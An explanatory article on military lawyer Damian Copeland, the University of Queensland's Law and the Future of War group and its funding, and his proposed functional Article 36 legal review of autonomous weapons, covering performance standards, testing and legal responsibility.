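# Damian Copeland and the University of Queensland's Law and the Future of War Group

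## The research group, its funding and Copeland's roles

Damian Copeland is an Australian military lawyer who writes mainly about how a state should decide whether a weapon that picks its own targets is lawful. For some years he served in the Australian Defence Force (ADF) while holding a part-time fellowship in Law and the Future of War, a research group at the University of Queensland's law school. The group, led by Rain Liivoja, an associate professor at the school, studies how law applies to new military technology. Most of Copeland's publications concern the legal review of weapons, a national procedure on which the group also published several reports in 2023 and 2024.

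### The duty to review a weapon

The procedure comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. Each state makes this determination for itself, and Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the result. The UK government (2016) said the purpose is to assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful.

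Most of the law that a reviewer applies is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. One part of IHL, weapons law, prohibits or restricts weapons because of their nature or effects. Some of its rules name a specific weapon. For example, states that have joined the treaty against lasers built to blind people permanently may not use them, however carefully a soldier aims them. Other rules cover any weapon with a certain effect, such as unnecessary suffering. Copeland teaches a paid online course for the HADR Institute that has a separate lesson on each kind of rule.

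Targeting law is the part of IHL that governs how attackers use force. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the duty of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. An ordinary rifle is lawful under weapons law, but a soldier who fires it at a civilian shopkeeper breaks the rule of distinction.

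A reviewer assessing a rifle can deal with weapons law and leave targeting law to the soldier. A reviewer can't simply do this with an autonomous weapon system (AWS), because it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. For example, a munition might circle over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dive on the radar without anyone approving the strike. Its software does part of what targeting law requires of the soldier, and a reviewer who examined only the warhead would miss this.

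The definition of an autonomous weapon system is disputed. The Australian Human Rights Commission has noted that no internationally agreed definition exists, and that most such weapons still need a person at least to switch them on. Diplomats have worked on a definition in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE adopted the report of its 2024 to 2026 sessions on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question in its subtitle of whether the outcome is "Consensus Without Agreement".

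Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defended relying on national reviews while that argument continues. They wrote that a properly conducted review can stop an inherently unlawful weapon, or restrict the use of a weapon that cannot predictably and reliably comply with IHL. They conceded that few states have an established practice and that no standard method exists. International comparison had begun only modestly, with the UK government counting fourteen states as the main participants in a 2015 forum on weapons reviews. Basic questions also remain open among scholars. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examined who must conduct a review, what they must review, and whether the duty exists in customary law, which would extend it to states outside the Protocol.

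### The group at Queensland

The University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War* page describes a group that studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" in security matters, particularly autonomous functions in military platforms, systems and weapons. It lists three partners: the defence research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), the University of New South Wales (UNSW) Canberra, and the Program on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies.

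Liivoja is a civilian academic with close ties to government. According to the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, he has held a visiting legal fellowship at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and travels to Geneva twice a year for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. His group also deals regularly with the Department of Defence and the Attorney-General's Department. These contacts help explain why the group's work on legal review reads as advice to the people who carry out reviews. They also make the group closer to the state than a campaign organisation would be.

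The group's research extends beyond weapons, and many of the publications listed on the University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page concern autonomous vehicles. Simon McKenzie wrote about whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a ship under the law of the sea, and about the use of such vessels for military surveillance in other states' economic zones. Eve Massingham wrote about uncrewed aircraft, including the legal importance of communications for flying them in peace and war. The two also examined what precautions armed forces must take when computers running artificial intelligence conduct operations against other computers. Brendan Walker-Munro examined whether Australian civil law should impose a duty of care for autonomous military systems, whether manufacturers should be strictly liable, and whether a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders makes sense for a machine. Other papers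 cover radio spectrum, workplace safety law and the medical enhancement of soldiers.

Tim McFarland wrote about the minimum human intervention that an autonomous attack requires. Lauren Sanders is the colleague whose work is closest to Copeland's subject. She wrote with him several times and co-wrote the reports of the expert meetings with Liivoja, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Netta Goussac and others. The University of Queensland lists Copeland as a co-author of a 2022 journal article with Liivoja and Sanders. He is not credited with writing the meeting reports, although he chaired at least one of the meetings.

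### Who paid, and until when

TAS was Australia's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a type of body the Department of Defence created to bring universities and companies together on military research. According to Jason Scholz (2021), then its chief executive, the government announced the non-profit company in July 2017 and it began work in mid-2018. Its money came from the federal Next Generation Technologies Fund, the Queensland government and directly from the ADF.

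The Australian Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) lists the main federal grant as A$55 million including tax, for a term from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. The department first entered A$50 million and then corrected the amount. The difference equals Australia's 10 per cent goods and services tax, so the correction probably reflects tax and not new money. That would also fit the "initial $50 million" that Defence Connect reported in its account of the centre's first six years.

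A much smaller sum went to law and ethics. The University of Queensland's press release *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) announced a $9 million, five-year study, supported by TAS and led jointly by Liivoja and Jai Galliott of UNSW Canberra. The university claimed it was the largest investment anywhere in understanding the social dimension of military robotics. The $9 million covers both universities, and the release does not give the Queensland group's share. Liivoja said the study aimed to clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and to find ways autonomy could improve compliance with the law. He added that in some high-risk circumstances such systems might be more reliable than people and save lives.

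That funding has ended. The University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* lists TAS as the programme's funding source and its duration as January 2019 to June 2024, the month the federal grant was also due to expire. DST, the defence department's science and technology arm, had planned for each such centre to run five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three. The programme's dates don't suggest that the Queensland lawyers benefited from an extension. Glen Schafer, Scholz's successor, was already talking to Defence Connect about the centre's "legacy", though he hoped it could continue in some role.

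The funder and the researchers worked closely together during the funding period. In 2022 Liivoja and Scholz published an article with four co-authors on a method for ethical artificial intelligence in defence. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) lists Kate Devitt under both the University of Queensland and TAS, and Copeland under the university alone. Group members disclosed the funding. Massingham's biography on the Lowy Institute's *Eve Massingham* page, for example, lists the Australian Government and TAS as the source and includes a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

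*Degrees of Defence*, by the campaign group SafeGround, argues that defence money reaches Australian universities through partnerships largely out of public view, with no central public database. The Queensland programme is easier to trace than that description suggests because its funder, dates and overall budget are public, though how the money is split between the two universities is not.

### The move to a new institute

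From July 2024, part of the group's activity continued under the name Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS). APILS (2025) says it aims to advance national and international law as a means to regional and international security. The clearest example of this change is the podcast *Law and the Future of War*, which Sanders and McKenzie edit and produce. The university's law school published it until July 2024, and APILS has published it since.

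The group and APILS share many of the same people. Law and the Future of War's *A functional approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists Liivoja, Sanders, Jevglevskaja and Copeland all under the institute's name for an APILS webinar on 21 November 2024. The university published the reports of the first two expert meetings, and APILS published the report of the third, held in March 2025.

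The group's podcast and its work on the expert meetings moved to APILS, but Queensland has kept the group's web pages and list of papers, and some of its people still hold university appointments. The ANU National Security College's *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders CSC* page describes Sanders as both an adjunct associate professor at Queensland and a director of APILS. She is also a research fellow at another Queensland body, the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. The latest reports on Queensland's list of the group's papers are from 2024.

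### Copeland's career

Copeland reviewed weapons as a military lawyer before he proposed a way to review autonomous ones. According to his doctoral student profile at the Australian National University (*Damian Copeland*), he joined the Army Legal Corps in 2006. As a lawyer in the Department of Defence's Directorate of Operations and Security Law, he completed Article 36 reviews of a range of new weapons entering service. The profile does not date that posting, but it gives his rank as lieutenant colonel, so the reviews came before his promotion to colonel. His military career is longer than his legal one, with over thirty years of service according to his page on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog (*Damian Copeland*).

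Copeland was writing about the legal review of new weapons before the later funding, and before either TAS as a company or the Queensland programme had started. The University of Queensland's *Dr Damian Copeland* profile lists a 2014 book chapter on the legal review of new technology weapons and two 2016 conference papers. He gave the first, on Article 36 and new technology, in Vancouver in May, and the second, *Nine questions concerning the legal review of autonomous weapons*, in Seoul in September. In 2017 he and Luke Reynolds published *How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'*, an article on reviewing weapons with artificial intelligence.

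Copeland next took up the Queensland fellowship, which he held by about October 2021, when the Red Cross blog carried an article he wrote with Sanders. His University of Queensland profile says that his research concerns export controls, the arms trade and sanctions as they apply to autonomous military systems. But judging by their titles, eight of the eleven works listed on the same page are about reviewing weapons or cyber capabilities, and none mentions exports.

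Meanwhile, Copeland was writing a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University on the Article 36 review of autonomous weapons. His Queensland profile lists the doctorate among his qualifications, but the biography there still describes him as working towards it, a sign that the text is out of date. A book followed in 2024, setting out his "functional" approach to review.

Copeland also had a commercial role. *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an episode of Law and the Future of War from around 2022, introduces him as a part-time fellow, a serving member of the ADF and a director at International Weapons Review, a legal practice specialising in new technology weapons. An undated fact sheet from the research centre, Trusted Autonomous Systems, lists the practice among its participating small companies and the University of Queensland among its participating universities. The sheet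 does not link the practice to any project or payment.

In the ADF, Copeland has been Director, Operations and International Law. The directorate of that name convened the second expert meeting in Sydney in April 2024. The meeting's report, which barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024) quotes, names Colonel Damian Copeland as chair. He was acting for the state in that role, and his university colleagues then wrote up the process.

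Copeland's most recent dated activity is in private practice. In June 2025 he hosted the online launch of Lawful by Design, which Article 36 Legal's *Launch Event* notice describes as an initiative to bring IHL into the design and purchase of new weapons. Article 36 Legal, a practice that specialises in legal reviews, is separate from Article 36, the British campaign group whose director, Richard Moyes, coordinated the Stop Killer Robots coalition until 2024. The practice later organised an industry workshop with Deakin University in October 2025. Copeland's biography at the HADR Institute calls him an international law practitioner and mentions no military or university post. Private legal work and training therefore look like his current occupation, and his Queensland profile, which still calls him a serving officer and a fellow, looks out of date.

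### Reading one author in three roles

Copeland reviewed weapons for the Australian state, wrote academic work on how to review them, and was a director of a business that specialised in such reviews. The first role is an advantage for readers because Copeland's account of the work draws on it, and few academics who write about Article 36 have had to complete a review for a weapon entering service. The account is also hard to check from outside government, because states rarely publish their reviews.

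The Lieber Institute's *COL Damian Copeland* page gives Copeland's military rank beside two articles on autonomous weapons, while his chapter with Devitt identifies him only by his university. Neither text is a statement of Australian policy. The podcast carries a notice that speakers' views do not necessarily reflect those of any government or defence department unless the speaker expressly says so. The Lieber Institute, part of the United States Military Academy at West Point, also states that authorship does not indicate affiliation with either.

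Copeland's business interest was also disclosed on the podcast, alongside his other two posts. It is still relevant when he argues for earlier or more extensive legal review, because his practice offered that service. The argument should be judged on its reasons, as it would be if he had no practice.

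## How Copeland would review an autonomous weapon

Copeland would keep the review that states already use for conventional weapons and add a step for software that performs targeting functions. He would also have lawyers start their review earlier and continue it after the weapon enters service. He developed these ideas between 2017 and 2024, partly with colleagues, and the ADF has since put some of them into its guide for reviewers.

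### The traditional review

Few states disclose how they review weapons, but Copeland found enough common practice to describe a "traditional" review. He set out its four steps in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024).

The reviewer first asks whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare under the state's own definition. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing. This step can decide whether lawyers review military software. Buchan would review Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest people and buildings to attack, because they inform targeting even though humans make the final decision. He would not review software used only for a ship's navigation. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so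 its lawyers might leave out all three systems.

Next, the reviewer checks whether any rule that binds the state specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon. If none does, the third step is to apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. At this step, the reviewer can approve a weapon for some uses only. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. In his view, the rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, not equipment, so a reviewer could approve the weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but not against personnel.

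In the fourth step, a state can add limits from national policy, such as keeping a weapon out of towns even where the law would allow it. Sanders and Copeland also include the Martens clause in this step. Under that treaty provision, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. Buchan treats the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules, and argues that Article 36 does not require an ethical or policy review. On his reading, a state may skip most of the fourth step.

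The reviewer then recommends that the state treat the weapon as lawful, lawful with restrictions on its use, or unlawful.

### Why Copeland wants an extra step

A traditional reviewer examines the weapon's normal or expected use and presumes that its user will obey targeting law. Sanders and Copeland used the example of a heavy machine gun to show why that presumption fails for an autonomous weapon. The reviewer checks the gun and its ammunition, but does not ask whether the gunner will spare an enemy who surrenders, because the gunner and the state are already legally accountable for that.

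If engineers mount the same gun on a machine that defends itself, the machine's software has to recognise a surrender. Sanders and Copeland therefore wanted the reviewer to assess in detail the rules on civilians, surrender, the wounded and precautions.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland concluded that the traditional process is "insufficient" to determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful, because it does not consider targeting law in detail. He was more cautious in his 2024 post for the Lieber Institute, writing that the risks of autonomy "may" oblige states to modify their reviews. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, a later post on the same site, is similarly cautious and suggests that states may need "some variations" to the usual approach.

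The argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. A commander can personally apply most of targeting law before launching a radar-seeking munition over an empty stretch of sea, but not before sending an armed vehicle to patrol a village road for a week, because nobody knows in advance who will walk along the road.

### The functional review

Copeland calls the extra step a functional review. It covers the weapon's software, including any artificial intelligence, but only the functions that targeting law governs. In 2020, when the ADF and the manufacturer BAE Systems were testing armoured personnel carriers that could drive with or without a crew, Sanders and Copeland similarly argued that the vehicle and its communications matter to the reviewer only so far as they enable or restrict the weapon's autonomous operation. The functional review can come before the traditional steps, or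 after them if a state is adding artificial intelligence to an existing weapon.

In *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022), Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders tried out adapted reviews on three fictional weapons at different points of development and acquisition. Buchan cites the article when he describes an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In his example, tests show that the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather.

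Suppose that a state wants this vehicle to guard a military airfield and to fire without asking an operator. The airfield and the details that follow are only an illustration, and none of these authors uses them. The vehicle passes the traditional steps quickly. It is a weapon, no treaty specifically bans it, its gun fires ordinary bullets that can be aimed, and national policy adds no limits. But nobody has yet asked whether the software can tell a soldier from a farm worker. Copeland's eight elements would bring that question into the review:

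1. The reviewer identifies the IHL rules that govern each targeting function. Choosing a person as a target engages the rule of distinction. Continuing to fire engages the ban on attacking someone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.
2. The reviewer sets a standard of compliance for each function, meaning how well the software must perform for the state to accept it as lawful.
3. The reviewer describes where the vehicle will work. This airfield has a fence, a public road along one side, farm workers in the nearby fields and frequent fog.
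4. The reviewer obtains technical and performance data. A state that buys the vehicle abroad can't rely on the seller's legal opinion or on another state's review, as Buchan points out, so it should secure access to test data before it signs the contract.
5. The reviewer analyses the legal risk of each function in each setting. Engineers run the vehicle through realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. They find that it identifies soldiers reliably on a slow patrol in clear weather, but mistakes farm workers for soldiers when it drives fast through fog.
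6. The reviewer decides how much human control the vehicle needs. It might fire without approval inside the fence on a clear day, but need an operator's approval in fog or near the road. An operator might also have to weigh any expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.
7. The reviewer confirms who is responsible for what. A commander might answer for the patrol area and the operator for each shot that needs approval.
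8. The reviewer identifies problems with reliability, predictability or explainability that create legal risk. Buchan warns that if no one can explain a good test record technically, the weapon's compliance may be "more luck than judgement". The reviewer might then limit the vehicle to conditions close to those of the tests.

At the end of the review, the reviewer would permit some functions under stated conditions. Sanders and Copeland gave a simpler example of this. A drone can identify a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but has to come within 30 metres when smoke or cloud obscures the objective. The reviewer would restrict the drone's use to those distances in those conditions.

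They suggested recording such findings in a matrix. One line might cover the ability to tell a civilian object from a particular military objective. It would list the data the system needs, the light, the distance from the sensor, and whether the ground is open or built up. Engineers could design and train the system against the same matrix. If the system falls short on any line, they can develop it further, or the state can restrict or forbid its use for that task.

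This step is a lot of work for one weapon, and Copeland accepts that it needs people from several disciplines, not just lawyers. A state with two or three lawyers reviewing weapons part-time would struggle to complete it.

### Review from design to service

Copeland also wants to spread the review over the weapon's life, in three stages. The informative stage begins before there is a weapon to test. Lawyers use the state's legal obligations and the weapon's planned role to work out legal requirements for the designers. For the airfield vehicle, a lawyer could tell the engineers that the software must recognise surrender before they choose the sensors. Sanders and Copeland suggested that lawyers take part in state-sponsored research for this purpose, for example at the American defence research agency DARPA or Australia's TAS.

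In the determinative stage, the reviewer uses a real design, technical data and test results to complete the traditional steps and, for an autonomous weapon, the functional review. The state then has a decision on legality, with any restrictions, before it uses the weapon in armed conflict. Existing reviews already include much of this work.

The governance stage covers the weapon's time in service. The state considers experience from operations, changes to the software and plans to use the weapon somewhere new, and can then confirm the approval, tighten the conditions or review a function again. If a commander wanted to move the airfield vehicle to a town, for example, the original approval would not cover the crowds and traffic there. Copeland's book places environmental and operational certification in this stage and connects it with Article 82 of the Protocol, under which states must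 make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. Those advisers would be well placed to notice when a weapon's use has moved beyond what the reviewer approved.

### From six questions to a book

Parts of this scheme are older than its name. In their 2017 article, Copeland and Reynolds proposed testing a weapon's software in stages, beginning with its code and moving on to virtual and physical trials. Sanders and Copeland took up that idea in 2020 and organised the review around six questions:

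- When should the review occur?
- Which components need review?
- How should the reviewer assess artificial intelligence?
- Which legal obligations apply?
- What standard must the weapon meet?
- Which functions should the state prohibit or restrict?

The 2020 piece already called for review to continue throughout the weapon's life. In his thesis, Copeland added a separate functional step and divided the process into three stages. He also made human control and lines of responsibility separate elements, whereas the 2020 piece had raised human input and control more generally.

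The book-length version, Copeland (2024), came out in October, seven months after the Lieber Institute post. In the first half, Copeland asks whether the traditional review is enough for autonomous weapons, and in the second half he sets out the functional step and the three stages. The core proposal is the same in the thesis, the post and the book, so they should not count as independent support for it.

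### Does Article 36 require this?

One objection is that Copeland gives the reviewer a job that belongs to the commander. On this view, Article 36 requires the reviewer to determine only whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Whether a particular attack is lawful depends on facts nobody has at the time of the review.

American practice follows this division. Lawyers first evaluate whether the law of war would prohibit a new weapon in itself, and later review the specific operations that use it, according to a US government statement reproduced in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE). The GGE's 2023 consensus report, which the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* quotes, similarly calls on reviewers to assess whether autonomous weapons are "capable of being used" in conformity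 with international law.

Copeland accepts the division for weapons that people operate. But an autonomous weapon has targeting functions built into it, he argues, so a reviewer has to establish whether it can perform them lawfully. The airfield commander can choose where the vehicle patrols, but can't correct its software when it mistakes a farm worker's tool for a rifle. The reviewer has to find out in which conditions the software performs well enough for a commander to rely on it, but doesn't have to predict every attack.

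The treaty text gives this reply some support. Article 36 refers to prohibitions "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol, which contains the main targeting rules. A reviewer who stops after finding one lawful use has shown that the weapon is not prohibited in all circumstances, but not whether it is prohibited in some. In its 2023 report, the GGE also asks reviewers to consider technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of targets. Reviewers would need much of the same information for a functional review.

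Buchan's 2026 article is a useful check because he did not belong to the Queensland group. He agrees with the objectors that commanders usually apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, because they know the battlefield better than a reviewer does. He gives the example of a soldier who hears movement in dense woodland. If she fires blindly, she probably commits an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that woodland. A reviewer who examined her rifle years earlier could not have determined whether her attack would be indiscriminate.

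But Buchan says reviewers must still ask whether a weapon makes it harder to comply with targeting law and, if it does, attach conditions that become part of the commander's operating rules. He calls this a "dyadic process", meaning that the reviewer informs the commander's later decisions. For the armed vehicle, he would have the reviewer give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle can distinguish civilians. For Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks targets to their homes, the reviewer would require commanders to estimate civilian harm carefully before any attack and to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present.

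Buchan and Copeland would therefore probably place similar restrictions on the vehicle. They disagree more about the governance stage. Buchan rejects the view that Article 36 requires continuous review throughout a weapon's life, and he cites the 2022 article and the Australian guide as examples of that view. In his reading, a state must review a weapon again when the weapon changes materially or the state's legal obligations change. He agrees that the duty begins as soon as a state studies a new weapon, although an early review can be less intensive.

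Buchan's reading supports Copeland's first two stages and bringing targeting law into the review. But it does not make the eight elements compulsory, and Copeland writes that states "may" adopt the functional step and design their own process. Constant monitoring between material changes is easier to defend as sensible policy than as a duty under Article 36.

### The Australian guide and its trial

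Australia already required legal reviews before it adopted any of this. Rules that its Department of Defence released under freedom of information law required staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point for a new or materially modified weapon. The lawyers had to complete a review before the weapon entered service.

In March 2024 Copeland announced that the ADF had revised its internal guide. Part I contains definitions, an overview of the process and individual responsibilities. Part II takes legal officers through the traditional steps and Australia's international obligations. Part III is new and adds analysis for emerging technology, including autonomous weapons, based on the functional step that Copeland had proposed in his academic work. He held a senior legal post in the ADF when the guide adopted his proposal.

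The guide is now public in a version dated 10 April 2024, and Responsible Bytes, a podcast on which Copeland has appeared, links to it. Buchan quotes the guide's commitment to extend the review of autonomous weapons across their lifecycle, and a provision that lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to "employment considerations". That provision suits a functional review, which is likely to produce conditional approvals.

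Publishing the guide has some value even if Australia keeps its individual reviews secret. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) argues that states can build confidence by explaining how, when and against which standards they review weapons, without disclosing the results. Other governments can now compare Australia's procedure with their own, though they can't tell from the guide how strictly Australian reviewers apply it.

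The ADF planned to trial the functional step for 12 to 24 months from March 2024, so the trial should have ended by March 2026. The Department of Defence does not appear to have published a result. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists a later article by Copeland, in a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, on legal reviews across the "Military AI Assurance Lifecycle". A trial could add evidence from real reviews about whether developers handed over the data, how long the extra step took, and whether it changed any decision about a weapon.

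## Standards, testing and responsibility

A functional review shows how well a weapon performs each targeting task and in which conditions, but the state still has to decide what level of performance is good enough. No treaty specifies, for example, whether the airfield vehicle would be lawful if it correctly identified 98 of every 100 farm workers.

Sanders and Copeland took up the problem in *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. Earlier that year, a UN panel had reported that forces in Libya used an autonomous armed drone against retreating troops, so the problem was no longer hypothetical. Sanders and Copeland acknowledge that the post raises more questions than it answers.

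### How well a machine must perform

Reviewers are not supposed to invent legal standards, but no international standards exist for machines. Sanders and Copeland therefore think each state has to turn its own obligations into requirements that engineers can build to and test against.

A state could require human equivalence, meaning that the machine does as well as a person in the same situation, or it could specify the behaviour or level of performance it wants, regardless of what a person would have managed. Human equivalence seems the natural choice because IHL already holds people to a standard of reasonableness, but Sanders and Copeland doubt that anyone can establish whether a machine matches a person, because conflict is so varied and uncertain. An average can also mislead. Suppose soldiers at the airfield misidentify two people in 100 and the vehicle misidentifies only one, but nearly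 all the people it misidentifies are farm workers carrying long tools. The vehicle makes fewer mistakes overall but puts the farm workers in more danger.

There is also no single human standard to copy. Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad, whose 2023 article the University of Queensland lists among the group's papers, noted that an international tribunal has used "reasonable belief" while at least two states tell their forces to have "reasonable certainty". They also quoted a 2017 position from International Weapons Review, a practice where Copeland was later a director, that machines should be at least equivalent to a trained human operator and should exceed that level where possible. The 2021 post says only that a state "may" require more of a machine than of a person.

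They expect the standard to vary with the setting and to be higher in a city than in a remote, uninhabited area. Some invented numbers show why. A weapon that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a tank would make about two mistakes a year in a desert where it meets two civilian vehicles a week, but ten a day in a city where it meets 500 a day.

Sanders and Copeland illustrated what the software would have to recognise with the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the standard of a "reasonable military commander" to assess whether an attack was disproportionate. It treated clothing, activity, age and gender as relevant to whether a person was a civilian. For objects, it looked at movement, shape, colour and speed.

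A sensor can measure colour and speed, but activity is much harder to assess because a man digging beside a road might be repairing a drain or burying a bomb. A commander also weighs the indicators against each other and against whatever else is known about the area, and the list gives no method for doing this. A state that wants software to do it has to decide the weighting beforehand for every place where it plans to use the weapon.

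The choice of standards is the least settled part of Copeland's scheme. Two states could run the same tests on the same vehicle and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different standards. Writing for Opinio Juris in July 2026, Netta Goussac and Liivoja concede that a legal review cannot settle which standards should govern military AI or bring states to a common reading of the law, because it is a procedure for applying existing law.

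### Who answers for a failure

A completed review establishes only that a state can field the weapon consistently with IHL. The state remains responsible for what happens afterwards and may have to pay compensation for violations. Sanders and Copeland point to the International Fact-Finding Commission, a rarely used mechanism under Additional Protocol I, which might examine how the state reviewed the weapon and what the review found. A state that had skipped the review, or set its standard too low, would be in a weak position.

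Such an inquiry would need evidence. Engineers can trace the decisions of some neural networks back to the sensor data, but others are "black boxes". A state therefore has to decide during development what records the weapon will keep. A log of who activated it is fairly easy to produce, but records good enough for a criminal investigation are harder to produce. The Articles of War post leaves open which of the two the law requires.

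Sanders and Copeland would judge a commander's precautions in light of the commander's reliance on a function that people used to perform. Criminal guilt is harder to judge, because it normally depends on what the accused intended and knew. A commander might deploy a weapon designed to recognise the Galić indicators, knowing that it cannot do so in the environment where it will be used. Sanders and Copeland ask whether this is the war crime of wilful killing if the weapon then kills civilians, but they don't answer.

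A careful review would help a prosecutor here. A commander who had read that the airfield vehicle was unreliable in fog, and used it in fog anyway, would struggle to claim ignorance. But if the commander followed every condition and the vehicle still shot a farm worker, it may be that nobody had a guilty mind. Different people design, program, train, test and deploy the system, some without knowing how the military will use their work. Calls for "meaningful human control" do not solve this problem. Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires such control, and a state that accepts the idea must still decide how much control is meaningful.

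The law is least settled for manufacturers. Sanders and Copeland say it is unclear whether negligence applies in armed conflict and how far product liability does. They give the example of biased data that leads a weapon to misidentify people by gender or ethnicity. Cases about self-driving vehicles offer little guidance, because responsibility in them has generally fallen on the human controller rather than the designer. Exports add a further complication, because a company may assure a foreign buyer that its weapon complies with IHL even though the buyer's obligations differ from those of the state the company had in mind. Under strict liability, which Walker-Munro examined in 2022, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still need a court willing to apply it in armed conflict.

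According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the group described Defence's management of AI as "confused and convoluted" from a policy perspective in a submission to an inquiry, and asked for more transparency about responsibility. Sanders, Rosie Cavdarski and Liivoja wrote *Responsibility for military autonomous systems*, a workshop report that the University of Queensland published in 2024.

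### Working with companies before the design is fixed

In October 2021, three weeks after the post on standards, Copeland and Sanders made a more optimistic case on the Red Cross blog. They wrote that an ordinary review sets a minimum and usually comes at the end of development. Under "review-led design", lawyers would advise companies early and also look for ways technology could reduce civilian harm.

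Copeland and Sanders give the example of an American airstrike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 that targeted two Islamic State fighters on a roof. American and Iraqi forces apparently did not know that up to 150 displaced civilians were sheltering in the building. An estimated six of them survived. Copeland and Sanders suggest that many small drones, with software that combines their video and marks civilians on targeting maps, might have given commanders better information. They acknowledge that poor weather had limited observation for two days before the strike.

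Their other example is the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. American forces had the hospital's coordinates, but the aircrew did not consult the no-strike list. Image recognition that identifies a red cross or other protected emblem could have added another check.

Kunduz is the weaker example because the military already had the information that would have saved the hospital, so another source would have helped only if it had interrupted the attack. Copeland and Sanders also report a general objection to precision technology, which is that more precise weapons make attacks lawful in towns where cruder ones would have been forbidden, and the accumulated damage can still devastate a city. They do not try to refute this, but argue that armed forces will adopt the technology anyway, so designers should build in protection for civilians.

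As a practical measure, they describe Australia's Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which comes from *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a report by the defence department's science and technology arm. The company and the department use the plan to discuss legal and ethical requirements repeatedly during design and purchase. The company learns early which requirements its product must meet, which may save it an expensive redesign. This benefit is plausible, but the authors give no example of a weapon that went through the process and no figures for the time or money saved.

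Copeland's legal practice has since presented the argument to industry. Its Lawful by Design initiative encourages attention to IHL in research "well before formal Article 36 reviews", according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop*.

### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Even a well-designed weapon will not keep the same software for long. States that review weapons generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view of changes that alter a weapon's function. This works well enough for a rifle, but Goussac and Liivoja point out that suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service, then update or retrain it while it is in use.

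They also propose a legal basis for later reviews outside Article 36, in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. That duty isn't limited to "new" weapons or to the period before use, so it fits software that changes in the field. This partly answers Buchan's objection to continuous review, which rests on the wording of Article 36. But the argument depends on reading Common Article 1 as a duty of due diligence that includes reviewing weapons.

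Many systems learn only during development, and engineers freeze the software before anyone uses it. McFarland and Assaad wrote about weapons that go on learning in the field, which are harder to review. Before such a weapon enters service, a reviewer could in principle assess everything it might learn. McFarland and Assaad doubt that this is feasible except for tightly constrained systems, because nobody can list all the events the weapon might meet or all its possible responses.

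Many writers recommend periodic reviews of weapons that can keep learning after deployment. McFarland and Assaad agree, provided that each review covers both what the weapon does now and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and reviewing a behaviour after the weapon has learned it may be too late. If the reviewer can't be sufficiently certain what the weapon might learn, the state has to restrict the learning. A review every three months, for example, is acceptable only if the reviewer can say what the weapon might learn in three months.

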